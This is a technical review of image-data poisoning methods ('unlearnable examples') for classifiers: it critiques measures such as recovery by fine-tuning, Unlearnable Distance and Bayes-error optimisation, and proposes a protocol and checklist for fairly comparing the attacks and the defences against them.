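Wang and colleagues did this with a fifth of the clean training set. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from about 12% to 78.6% for networks trained on EM-poisoned images and to 72.4% for those trained on PUE-poisoned images. On CIFAR-100, it reached 43.0% and 32.2%, respectively. Most of the recovery on CIFAR-10 took place within a distance of 1.0, an average change of about 0.0003 per weight. By comparison, two separately trained networks were 33 apart.

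Zhang and colleagues extended the test to six poisons: class-wise and sample-wise EM, PUE, OPS, TAP and TUE. Accuracy recovered substantially for all six on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and TAP was among the easiest to undo. They call this *shallow* unlearnability, meaning accuracy is low at the trained weights but high at nearby weights. TAP's result fits the earlier finding that retraining only the last layer of a TAP-trained model restores much of its accuracy.

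On the ImageNet subset, OPS and TUE appeared to resist recovery better because the networks trained on them had little accuracy left to recover. Before fine-tuning, these networks already had 57% and 56% accuracy, compared with 63% for clean training.

As with last-layer retraining, a trainer would do better to train a new network on the clean images, since training on a fifth of CIFAR-10 alone gives about 84% accuracy. The clean images may also have supplied most of the recovered knowledge. To separate their contribution from what the network had already learned, the tester would have to apply the same fine-tuning to a network that had never seen the protected images.

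Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison in experiments on machine unlearning. They poisoned one CIFAR-10 class, trained a network on the whole set, and then tried to remove the class from it. After two of the three removal methods, the network relearned the class more easily than a network retrained without that class did. This suggests that the original network had learned something about the class from the poisoned images, although the other nine classes were clean and probably helped.

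Wang and colleagues also report a best case, in which they fine-tune and measure accuracy on the same test images. EM reached 100% and PUE 99.6%. This shows that nearby weights can fit the test set, but a network can do that by memorising the labels. PUE's largest reported advantage, a 54.4% reduction in accuracy compared with OPS on CIFAR-100, comes from this best case.

Distance between weights is also a rough measure. In a ResNet-18, multiplying the weights of most layers by a constant hardly changes the output, because a normalisation step follows. The same $\eta$ is therefore a larger change for a network with small weights. Ye and colleagues observed that networks trained on poisoned data tend to have smaller weights than those trained on clean data, so a fair comparison between poisons would at least report $\eta$ relative to the size of the weights.

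### Unlearnable Distance

Ye and colleagues found that poisoned images remained useful for tasks such as segmentation, so they wanted a measure that does not depend on test accuracy in one task. Their measure is based on SAL, the largest change in training loss that a small change to one layer's weights can cause. They limit the weight change to an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.05 and use ten steps to search for the one that changes the loss most.

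To decide which layers still count as learnable, they train a network on clean data and sort its SAL values into two clusters after each pass. The cut-off $\beta$ is the midpoint between the two cluster centres, averaged over all passes. The *Unlearnable Distance* (UD) then compares the poisoned network with the clean one:

$$\mathrm{UD} = \frac{\frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p} n_p(t)}{\frac{1}{T_c}\sum_{t=1}^{T_c} n_c(t)}$$

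Here $n_p(t)$ and $n_c(t)$ are the numbers of parameter groups with SAL above $\beta$ after pass $t$, and $T_p$ and $T_c$ are the total numbers of passes. A UD near 0 means the poison has stopped most of the network from learning, and a UD of 1 means as much of the network is learning as with clean data. A smaller distance means stronger protection, despite the name.

The table gives test accuracy and UD for a ResNet-18.

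| Poison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 26.5%, UD 0.187 | 12.3%, UD 0.111 | 1.2%, UD 0.011 |
| REM | 30.3%, UD 0.464 | 20.3%, UD 1.000 | 4.9%, UD 1.280 |
| DeepConfuse | 18.5%, UD 0.301 | 54.7%, UD 0.996 | 5.0%, UD 1.828 |
| TAP | 29.9%, UD 1.639 | 33.8%, UD 1.213 | 1.2%, UD 2.269 |
| LSP | 10.2%, UD 0.343 | 2.2%, UD 0.373 | 4.4%, UD 1.796 |
| OPS | 12.0%, UD 0.157 | 10.1%, UD 0.009 | 3.3%, UD 1.430 |

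UD and test accuracy rank the six poisons fairly similarly on the two CIFAR datasets, with rank correlations of about 0.5 and 0.7, but on ImageNet the correlation is only about 0.1. EM and TAP both reduce ImageNet test accuracy to 1.2%, yet EM has the best UD and TAP the worst. Ye and colleagues see such cases as evidence that UD measures something test accuracy does not. That is plausible for TAP, whose features are useful, but it would be surprising if ImageNet networks learned almost twice as much from data poisoned with LSP or DeepConfuse as from clean data.

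The results with defences are stronger evidence against UD as a measure of protection. If UD measured protection, an effective defence should raise it. Ye and colleagues say that most defences raise it, except against TAP. The table compares their UD values for EM on CIFAR-10 with the accuracy that other teams measured. The first four accuracies come from APBench, and the limits for MixUp and CutOut come from Zhu and colleagues.

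| Defence against EM | UD | Test accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 20.8% |
| JPEG | 0.373 | 80.7% |
| Adversarial training | 0.120 | 82.5% |
| UEraser-Max | 0.127 | 93.6% |
| MixUp | 0.386 | at most 28% |
| CutOut | 0.470 | at most 28% |

UD ranks CutOut as the best of these defences and implies that adversarial training and UEraser-Max make the poison stronger. The ranking by accuracy is nearly the reverse, so a data owner who relied on UD would feel safest against the two methods that recover the most accuracy.

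The comparison between architectures has a different problem. UD is defined for a poisoned and a clean network of the same architecture, but the published values for TAP and OPS match a division by the ResNet-18's clean count of 3.32 for every architecture. Dividing by each architecture's own clean count gives quite different values:

| Network | Clean count | TAP, published | TAP, recalculated | OPS, published | OPS, recalculated |
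|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.32 | 1.639 | 1.64 | 0.157 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 1.256 | 6.04 | 0.340 | 1.64 |
| SENet-18 | 3.21 | 1.614 | 1.67 | 0.248 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 1.15 | 0.584 | 1.69 | 0.818 | 2.36 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that TAP's UD falls as the model becomes more complex, but the recalculated values don't fall. The clean count varies almost fivefold between a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, although both learn CIFAR-10 well, so it may reflect the architecture more than the amount of learning.

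### Raising the Bayes error

The measures so far examine networks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, look for a guarantee in the data instead. The *Bayes error* of a distribution is the lowest error rate that any classifier could have on it:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_c\, p(c\,|\,x)\big]$$

If 80% of the examples that look exactly like $x$ are dogs, even the best possible classifier mislabels 20% of them. The effect of a poison that raised this minimum error would not depend on the trainer's network or training method.

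No two photographs are exactly alike, so the probabilities have to come from similar ones. For image $i$, the estimated probability of class $c$ is a weighted share of the other images with that label:

$$\hat p(c\,|\,x_i) = \frac{\sum_{j\ne i} [y_j=c]\; s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{k\ne i} s(x_k,x_i)}, \qquad s(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The bracket $[y_j=c]$ is 1 if image $j$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ now sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Putting these estimates into the formula for $\beta$ gives an estimated Bayes error, which the poisoner raises using PGD with perturbations within 8/255. Because distances between raw pixels mean little, the method compares images by their ResNet-18 features.

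On CIFAR-10 this raised the estimated Bayes error from 0.057 to 0.245. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached 28% accuracy, and four other architectures reached 18% to 31%. Training on only half of the clean set gave 91.2% accuracy. Adding the other half with EM noise raised accuracy to 92.5%, while adding it with the new poison lowered accuracy to 69.7%. This mixed-data result is more impressive and deserves an independent repeat, because few poisons with a budget of 8/255 do such damage when half the images are clean.

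Adversarial training on the poisoned images gave 74.5% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call such a model largely unusable because its accuracy is 21.5% below that of a model trained on the original images. But adversarial training typically reaches only about 85% on clean CIFAR-10, so the poison accounts for roughly half of that gap.

The proof promises much less than the word "provably" suggests. It shows that, with small enough steps, the optimisation never lowers the *estimated* Bayes error. It gives no minimum increase. A second theorem shows that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of images $n$ grows, but its error limit contains the term

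$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\sigma^d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. With $d=512$, as for a ResNet-18, and $\sigma=0.5$, this term becomes small only when $n$ is far above $2^{512}$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

It is also doubtful that the true Bayes error rose to 25%, because the changes are faint and people can still label most of the poisoned pictures correctly. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier, including a person, can achieve. The classes overlap in the features of one ResNet-18, but another network can compute different features from the same pixels.

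Even a high true Bayes error on the poisoned images would not show that the protection works, because the owner cares about accuracy on clean images. If a quarter of the labels in a clean training set are replaced with random wrong ones, every classifier has an error of at least 25% on data labelled this way. With enough images, though, a network can still learn the right classes and do well on correctly labelled data. Conversely, EM images are very easy to classify, so their Bayes error is close to zero, yet a network trained on them fails on clean images.

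### Do the measures rank attacks alike?

No published comparison applies all of these measures to the same poisons, but EM, OPS, TAP and PUE appear often enough for a partial comparison on CIFAR-10. Each row lists the strongest protection first.

| Measure | Order |
|---|---|
| Test accuracy without a defence, in the SoK review | TAP, PUE, EM, OPS |
| Certified value as published | PUE, OPS, EM |
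| Certified value, unadjusted | EM, PUE, OPS |
| Accuracy after recovery with a clean fifth | OPS, PUE, EM |
| Unlearnable Distance | OPS, EM, TAP |

The measures other than test accuracy agree most closely about TAP. It leaves the lowest test accuracy in the SoK review, but it has by far the worst UD and is among the easiest poisons to undo by fine-tuning.

Otherwise, the measures produce mostly different rankings. OPS ranks last by test accuracy but first by recovery and UD. An adjustment of less than one percentage point changes the order of the certified values.

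None of these rankings predicts how well a poison works when a trainer uses a standard defence. In Wang and colleagues' tests, as in APBench, OPS withstood adversarial training but lost much of its effect to CutOut. PUE and EM withstood CutOut, with accuracies of 12% and 14%, but lost much of their effect to adversarial training. The strongest poison changed with the defence, and identifying it required training with each one.

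## How to run a fair comparison

Zhu and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with TUE reached 83% accuracy with JPEG compression at quality 10. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports only 60% for nominally the same attack, dataset and compression, so the gap must come from less obvious settings. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* notes that researchers still have no common criteria for judging unlearnable examples.

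The six steps below are in the order a tester has to make the decisions. The worked example is APBench, because the preprint by Qin and colleagues lists most of its settings and anyone can re-score its results.

### Step 1: Fix what each side knows

The tester first records how much of the training set the poisoner controls and whether the poisoner has the trainer's labels, clean images or a surrogate model. The tester also records whether the trainer has clean images, pretrained models or any knowledge of the attack. If one attack uses more information than the others, the comparison partly measures the effect of that extra information.

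BAIT computes its noise on a pretrained network, so *When Priors Backfire* also tested EM, REM and TUE with pretrained surrogates. Almost a third of BAIT's lead over REM came from the surrogate. EM and TUE improved by two points or less, so the surrogate explains very little of BAIT's lead over them.

In APBench's main tests, EM and REM use the same kind of network for their surrogate as the trainer uses, which could give them an unfair advantage over LSP and AR. The match doesn't seem to have helped EM, which left the matching network, ResNet-18, with 21% accuracy and four other networks with 14% to 16%.

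If only some of the images are poisoned, the tester also needs a model trained on only the clean images, as in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation*.

### Step 2: Match budgets and visibility

APBench gives each attack its customary budget, so the attacks may change an image by different amounts. Converting the budgets to the $\ell_2$ norm makes this visible. The table also gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common measure of image similarity. For an image with $n$ colour values between 0 and 1, it is

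$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -20\log_{10}\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A higher PSNR means a fainter change.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Largest $\ell_2$ norm | PSNR at that norm |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 1.74 | 30.1 dB |
| LSP | 1.30 | 32.6 dB |
| AR | 1.00 | 34.9 dB |

At these budgets, JPEG restores accuracy to 80.72% on EM and 80.14% on LSP, so the two attacks look equally easy to undo. But Qin and colleagues also tested LSP at a norm of 1.74, the largest that EM can reach, and JPEG then restored accuracy to only 42.83%. They report that result in a separate table of larger perturbations, beside EM at twice its usual budget, so a reader could easily miss the matched comparison with EM at its usual budget.

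Perturbations with equal norms aren't necessarily equally visible. LSP's flat coloured blocks may be easier to see than fine noise with the same norm, and Qin and colleagues class AR, but not LSP, as stealthy. A tester should therefore report the measured norms, at least one measure of visual similarity, and full-size sample images.

Some attacks, such as CUDA, have no norm limit. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tests CUDA both in its original form and in a version limited to 8/255. The same paper gives LSP an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.00, while APBench gives it 1.30, so even a "standard" budget needs checking.

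DUNE's colour shift has a soft limit of 20 dB PSNR, which corresponds to an $\ell_2$ norm of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than three times EM's maximum. Testing REM or SEM with the same limit would show how much of DUNE's strength comes from the looser limit.

The tester should also try at least two budgets with defences on. Zhu and colleagues found that, without a defence, MI-UE reduced accuracy to between 9.8% and 10.5% at every budget from 4/255 to 16/255.

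### Step 3: Make the poison again, or say whose it is

A weak reproduction of an older attack makes a new one look better. In the DUNE comparison, TAP left an undefended ResNet-18 with 31% accuracy, compared with 6% in APBench and 11% in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues, who developed DUNE, probably had a weaker version of TAP than its inventors did. The tester should try to reproduce each attack's original result and explain any large gap before going on.

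Using released poison avoids this problem but builds its inventors' choices into the comparison. On NTGA, JPEG at quality 10 gave 69% with APBench's released set and 79% in tests by Zhu and colleagues, who used fully connected surrogates instead of a convolutional one. The different sets may account for much of this gap, though the two teams also trained their models differently.

A tester who uses a released set also can't vary the budget or the dataset. Using one is still reasonable when an attack takes days to run, provided the paper names the exact file and gives its measured norms.

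Testers should also publish the poisoned sets they make. Schwarzschild and colleagues require this for their leaderboard of targeted attacks and backdoors, so that others can confirm the results. For attacks that draw random patterns, such as LSP and AR, one poisoned set isn't enough, because an unusually lucky draw would affect the results of every defence tested on it.

### Step 4: Tune every defence equally, away from the test set

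APBench uses JPEG at quality 10 throughout. Zhu and colleagues tried seven quality settings against seven attacks. Accuracy was 2 to 6 percentage points higher at quality 30 than at quality 10 for every attack. But for BAIT and a pretrained network, accuracy was 68% at quality 10 and 20% at quality 30. Tuning JPEG while leaving the other defences at their defaults, or the reverse, can easily change the ranking.

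The setting has to come from somewhere other than the final test. One workable method is this:

1. Set aside 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images before making any poison, and let neither side use them.
2. Choose a few development attacks with different kinds of noise, such as EM, TAP and LSP.
3. Give every defence the same number of trial settings, or the same computing time.
4. For each defence, keep the setting with the highest worst-case accuracy on the images set aside.
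5. Freeze that setting, then test it on the remaining attacks with the official test images.

A real trainer wouldn't have the 5,000 clean images, but would usually download a defence with default settings that its developers chose using clean images. This method imitates that situation.

Choosing settings by their test-set accuracy inflates the reported accuracy, because the highest score is partly luck. In the DUNE comparison, UEraser's accuracy on AR had a standard deviation of 5.6 points over three runs. If a tester tried five equally good settings once each and reported the best score, luck alone would add about 1.16 × 5.6 ≈ 6.5 points on average.

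*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) describes GAA, a defence tuned for only some of the attacks it was tested against. GAA uses gradients to find the image transformations that most increase a poisoned surrogate's loss. Dang, Sura and Xiong chose the set of candidate transformations separately for EM and NTGA, then reused EM's set for four other attacks.

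To test whether the gradients mattered, Dang and colleagues compared GAA with a random search that used the same transformations, surrogate and training procedure. With a ResNet-18, GAA reached 80.0% on EM and 85.9% on NTGA, while random search reached 77.3% and 80.3%. Random search did better on AR and DeepConfuse, two of the attacks that had no tuning of their own. A table with only EM and NTGA would not have shown this. However, they chose the transformations by the surrogate's loss on poisoned images, which requires no clean data. A trainer could therefore repeat the search on any scraped set without knowing the attack.

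Testers also often leave training length unequal. APBench trains for 60 passes with CutMix, CutOut or MixUp, 200 with JPEG, and 300 with UEraser-Max. According to its appendix, it also halves the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, every 100 passes. A CutMix model therefore trains at the starting rate throughout, while a UEraser-Max model gets two reductions, which usually improve accuracy noticeably.

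For undefended models on CIFAR-10, the preprint lists 200 training passes in its main text but 50 in its appendix. The appendix is probably right, because the training curves stop at 50 passes and an undefended run took at most 0.3 GPU-hours, compared with 1.0 for a 200-pass run with compression. However, the 94.32% accuracy reported for training on clean data would be surprisingly high after 50 passes at a constant learning rate, so it may come from a longer run.

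The benchmark team trained its own method, UEraser-Max, for the longest. That doesn't mean anyone favoured it on purpose, but a team that tests its own method should let the inventors of rival methods check the settings used for those methods, or have someone else run that part of the comparison.

### Step 5: Report more than one accuracy

**Accuracy after the last pass.** A model's test accuracy can rise early in training and fall once the model has learned the shortcut. Reporting the best pass assumes the trainer had clean test images and knew when to stop. The APBench preprint doesn't say whether its figures are for the best pass or the last.

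A fair comparison needs several runs. In the DUNE comparison, a VGG-19 trained with UEraser on LSP-poisoned data had a mean accuracy of 56% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Two runs near 80% and one near chance would produce roughly these figures, so a single run could have made the defence look either successful or useless.

APBench gives only one figure per combination, but its Gaussian blur runs allow a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. The blur is ineffective as a defence, so these runs nearly repeat the undefended ones, except that they train for longer (100 passes). Across nine attacks, the root-mean-square difference between the blurred and undefended results is 4.4 points. If chance explains all of this difference, a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.4/√2 ≈ 3.1 points. Models with a good defence may vary less, but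 gaps of two or three points in the table are weak evidence.

A fair comparison reports the accuracy of training on clean images with each defence. APBench's main table has no row for unpoisoned images, so it doesn't show whether JPEG leaves poison behind or damages the pictures. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* includes this row. Greyscale training gave 89.15% accuracy on EM and 88.84% on clean images, so greyscale had removed essentially all of EM's effect.

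The clean-image row is also useful when a defence fails. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization*, models trained on images poisoned by its attack, FUSE, reached 12% accuracy with D-VAE and 11% with orthogonal projection. The same defences gave 93% and 90% on clean images, so the poison must have caused the failure. The table doesn't include a diffusion purifier, the type of defence that did best against both DUNE and MI-UE.

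**Computing time.** On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used up to 1.0 GPU-hour for a run with image compression, 3.2 for UEraser-Max and 4.7 for adversarial training, all on V100 processors. AVATAR took 4 hours to purify the images, and training for 200 passes should add about one more. The trainer can reuse the purified images, however, so AVATAR takes slightly less total time than UEraser-Max once the trainer needs two networks.

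The report should also include how much compute the poisoner needs. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that REM takes more than 15 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and that its own attack takes less than one GPU-minute.

By these figures, the missing row for unpoisoned data would have taken under 20 GPU-hours to produce, in a study that used about 3,800 on V100s alone. A smaller comparison of nine attacks and clean data, under six conditions with three runs per combination, would take roughly 380 GPU-hours.

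**Outside data.** AVATAR needs a diffusion model trained on the clean versions of the protected images, while JPEG needs no outside data, so the two defences suit trainers with different resources. GAA falls between them because it uses a network pretrained on ImageNet to check whether a transformation has changed a picture too much. *When Priors Backfire* shows how to avoid overlap between the pretraining and poisoned classes. It pretrains a network on 100 ImageNet classes and tests the poison on 100 different ones.

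Qin and colleagues' journal version may have fixed some of these problems, but neither its abstract nor the notes in their GitHub repository mention equal budgets, equal training lengths or a row for unpoisoned data. Anyone citing the journal version's tables should check the paper for all three before assuming they are fixed.

### Step 6: Let each side adapt to the other

A comparison favours the trainer if it tests a fixed set of old attacks against newer defences, as APBench does, and favours the poisoner if it tests a new attack against old defences. A fair test follows the real order of events. The poisoner knows the public defences and designs the poison to survive them, for example by simulating them while computing the noise. The trainer then studies the finished attack and responds.

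The effort put into both the attack and the defence matters, because a weak defence can make an attack look robust. If Wang and colleagues had tried only random colour shifts and noise against DUNE, the attack would have seemed much harder to undo than it is.

Their better response, channel normalisation followed by JPEG, also works when the defender doesn't know which attack was used. Its accuracy on EM, REM, TAP, LSP, AR and SEP was between 79% and 82%, about the same as JPEG alone. When DUNE is added, its worst result across the seven attacks is 68%, compared with 57% for the purifier ECLIPSE and 29% for JPEG alone. An adaptive test can therefore produce a better general-purpose defence, which should be included in the next round of the comparison.

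The tester should give attackers and defenders a stated limit, such as a number of GPU-hours or trial designs, and report failed attempts. Ideally, people other than an attack's inventors should also try to break it.

### Average or worst case?

The next table scores APBench's main defences on CIFAR-10 in two ways. Accuracies are in per cent for a ResNet-18, over all nine attacks.

| Defence | Average | Worst case | Worst case without OPS |
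|---|---|---|---|
| UEraser-Max | 88.16 | 77.99 (OPS) | 79.05 (TAP) |
| AVATAR | 81.30 | 66.16 (OPS) | 75.62 (EM) |
| JPEG | 81.23 | 68.72 (NTGA) | 68.72 (NTGA) |
| Adversarial training | 71.71 | 14.95 (OPS) | 69.70 (NTGA) |
| Greyscale | 59.37 | 11.01 (TAP) | 11.01 (TAP) |
| Two-bit colour | 55.16 | 36.14 (AR) | 36.14 (AR) |

AVATAR is slightly ahead of JPEG on average but behind it in the worst case. Both gaps are too small to trust, given the estimated noise of three points per run. Adversarial training drops from fourth on average to fifth in the worst case, behind two-bit colour, because it can't undo OPS. This change is much more reliable than the one between AVATAR and JPEG.

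An average is reasonable if the trainer expects to meet these nine attacks equally often, which is unlikely. A poisoner who knows the defence will choose an attack that beats it, so the worst case is the better main score. But the worst case depends heavily on single results. Without OPS, AVATAR leads JPEG by seven points, and JPEG's worst case comes from the questionable NTGA set. The tester should therefore name the attack that produced each worst case and run that combination of attack and defence more times.

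### The recovery ratio

Accuracy with a defence doesn't show how much of the damage the defence repaired. The recovery ratio does:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{defended}} - A_{\text{undefended}}}{A_{\text{clean-trained}} - A_{\text{undefended}}}$$

It is 0 if the defence has no effect and 1 if the trainer does as well as with clean images and ordinary training. For JPEG on EM in APBench, it is

$$\frac{80.72 - 20.78}{94.32 - 20.78} = \frac{59.94}{73.54} \approx 81.5\%$$

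On HYPO, JPEG gives a higher accuracy, 85.21%, but recovers only 14.83 of the 23.94 percentage points lost, or about 61.9%. The undefended model already reached 70.38% on HYPO, so there was much less accuracy to recover.

The low ratio for HYPO mostly reflects the accuracy that JPEG loses even on clean images. Replacing the ceiling of 94.32% with the 85.38% that Liu, Zhao and Larson got with JPEG on clean images gives ratios of 93% for EM and 99% for HYPO, which reverses their order. These ratios are approximate because the 85.38% comes from another team's set-up. Testers should report the ratio with ordinary clean-trained accuracy as the ceiling, to show what the trainer gains overall, and again with clean-trained accuracy under the same defence, to show how much of the poison's effect is gone.

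The ratio also becomes meaningless when a poison does little damage without a defence. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, EntF lowered accuracy only from 94.45% to 91.96%. Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 then gave 75.72%, a recovery of −652%. The raw accuracies should always appear beside the ratio.

### Rank attacks by the best defence against them

Once an image is public, the trainer needs only one defence that works. An attack's score should therefore be the highest accuracy that any defence restores, with a lower score for a stronger attack. If $A(a,d)$ is the accuracy on attack $a$ with defence $d$, the scores for attacks and defences are

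$$S_{\text{attack}}(a) = \max_d A(a,d), \qquad S_{\text{defence}}(d) = \min_a A(a,d)$$

In APBench, this changes the order of the attacks considerably:

| Attack | No defence | Best defence | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 14.69 | JPEG | 78.48 |
| NTGA | 22.76 | UEraser-Max | 86.78 |
| TAP | 6.27 | AVATAR | 87.75 |
| HYPO | 70.38 | UEraser-Max | 88.44 |
| AR | 11.74 | UEraser-Max | 90.12 |
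| DeepConfuse | 15.19 | UEraser-Max | 92.17 |
| REM | 17.47 | UEraser-Max | 92.43 |
| LSP | 13.06 | UEraser-Max | 92.83 |
| EM | 20.78 | UEraser-Max | 93.61 |

LSP is the third-strongest attack when there is no defence, but the second-weakest against the best defence. HYPO does the least damage when there is no defence, but ranks fourth against the best one.

Averaging accuracy over defences would reward an attack for beating methods that no sensible trainer would use against it. Adding useless defences to the test would lower the average without making anyone's photos safer. In the DUNE comparison, SEM looks much stronger than REM on average, holding accuracy to 41% compared with 52%. With the best defence, accuracy reaches 86% under SEM and 82% under REM, so REM looks stronger.

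A trainer without clean test images can't tell which defence has worked best, but this hardly matters in APBench. Always using UEraser-Max would give at least 77.99% accuracy, and picking the best defence for each attack would give at least 78.48%. If the two figures are far apart in another comparison, the tester should report both.

Taking the maximum over defences also favours lucky runs, so the tester should rerun the winning defence with new random seeds. The tester should date the score too, since better defences can only raise it.

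### Protocols in recent papers

Ye and colleagues took their poison, training and defence settings from APBench in 2025, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare but carries over the unequal budgets and training lengths. Four papers from 2026 each chose their own protocol:

| Work | Budgets | Runs in the main tables | Clean-trained accuracy with defences | How it compares attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
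| *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* | Customary ones, plus CUDA at 8/255 | Single figures | Yes | Under each augmentation |
| Zhu and colleagues | 8/255 for most attacks | Single figures | Yes | By the best defence |
| *When Priors Backfire* | 8/255 for BAIT | Averages of five | Yes | Under each defence |
| Wang and colleagues | 8/255 plus a colour shift for DUNE | Three, with standard deviations | No | By the average |

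Wang and colleagues give the best account of random variation, but their 23% average for DUNE includes the undefended result as one of eight conditions. An owner deciding whether to rely on DUNE needs to know the accuracy with the best defence. The paper gives clean-trained accuracy only as 80% to 90%, so a reader can't tell how much each defence reduces accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues' scoring is closer to what an owner needs, but without repeated runs, MI-UE's lead of 2.4 points over SEM may be due to chance. Training lengths also differ. Wang and colleagues use 80 passes, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* uses 100, and Zhu and colleagues usually use 200. A method that needs long training, such as UEraser, will look worse in the shorter tests.

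### Reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Poisoner | Share of images controlled, knowledge of labels, surrogate, clean data used |
| Trainer | Knowledge of the attack, network, pretrained weights, clean images available |
| Partly poisoned sets | Accuracy of a model trained on the clean share alone |
| Budget | Norm and limit, measured $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ size, results for at least two budgets |
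| Visibility | A similarity measure such as PSNR, and sample pictures at full size |
| Source of the poison | Regenerated or released, exact file, original accuracy and reproduced accuracy |
| Tuning | Settings tried for each defence, images and attacks used to choose, date of the final choice |
| Training | Passes, learning-rate schedule and augmentation for every condition, including no defence |
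| Accuracy | Result after the last pass, with the mean and standard deviation of at least three runs |
| Ceilings | Clean-trained accuracy without a defence and with each defence |
| Recovery | Both versions of the ratio, beside the raw accuracies |
| Cost | GPU-hours and processor type for making the poison, purifying and training |
| Outside data | Every pretrained model, what it was trained on, and any overlap with the protected images |
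| Adaptation | What each side knew, the effort allowed, and all attempts, including failures |
| Score for defences | Worst case over attacks, the attack responsible, and the average |
| Score for attacks | Accuracy with the best defence, which defence it was, and the date |
| Interests | Which of the tested methods the testers invented |
| Release | Code, poisoned sets, random seeds and the full table of results |
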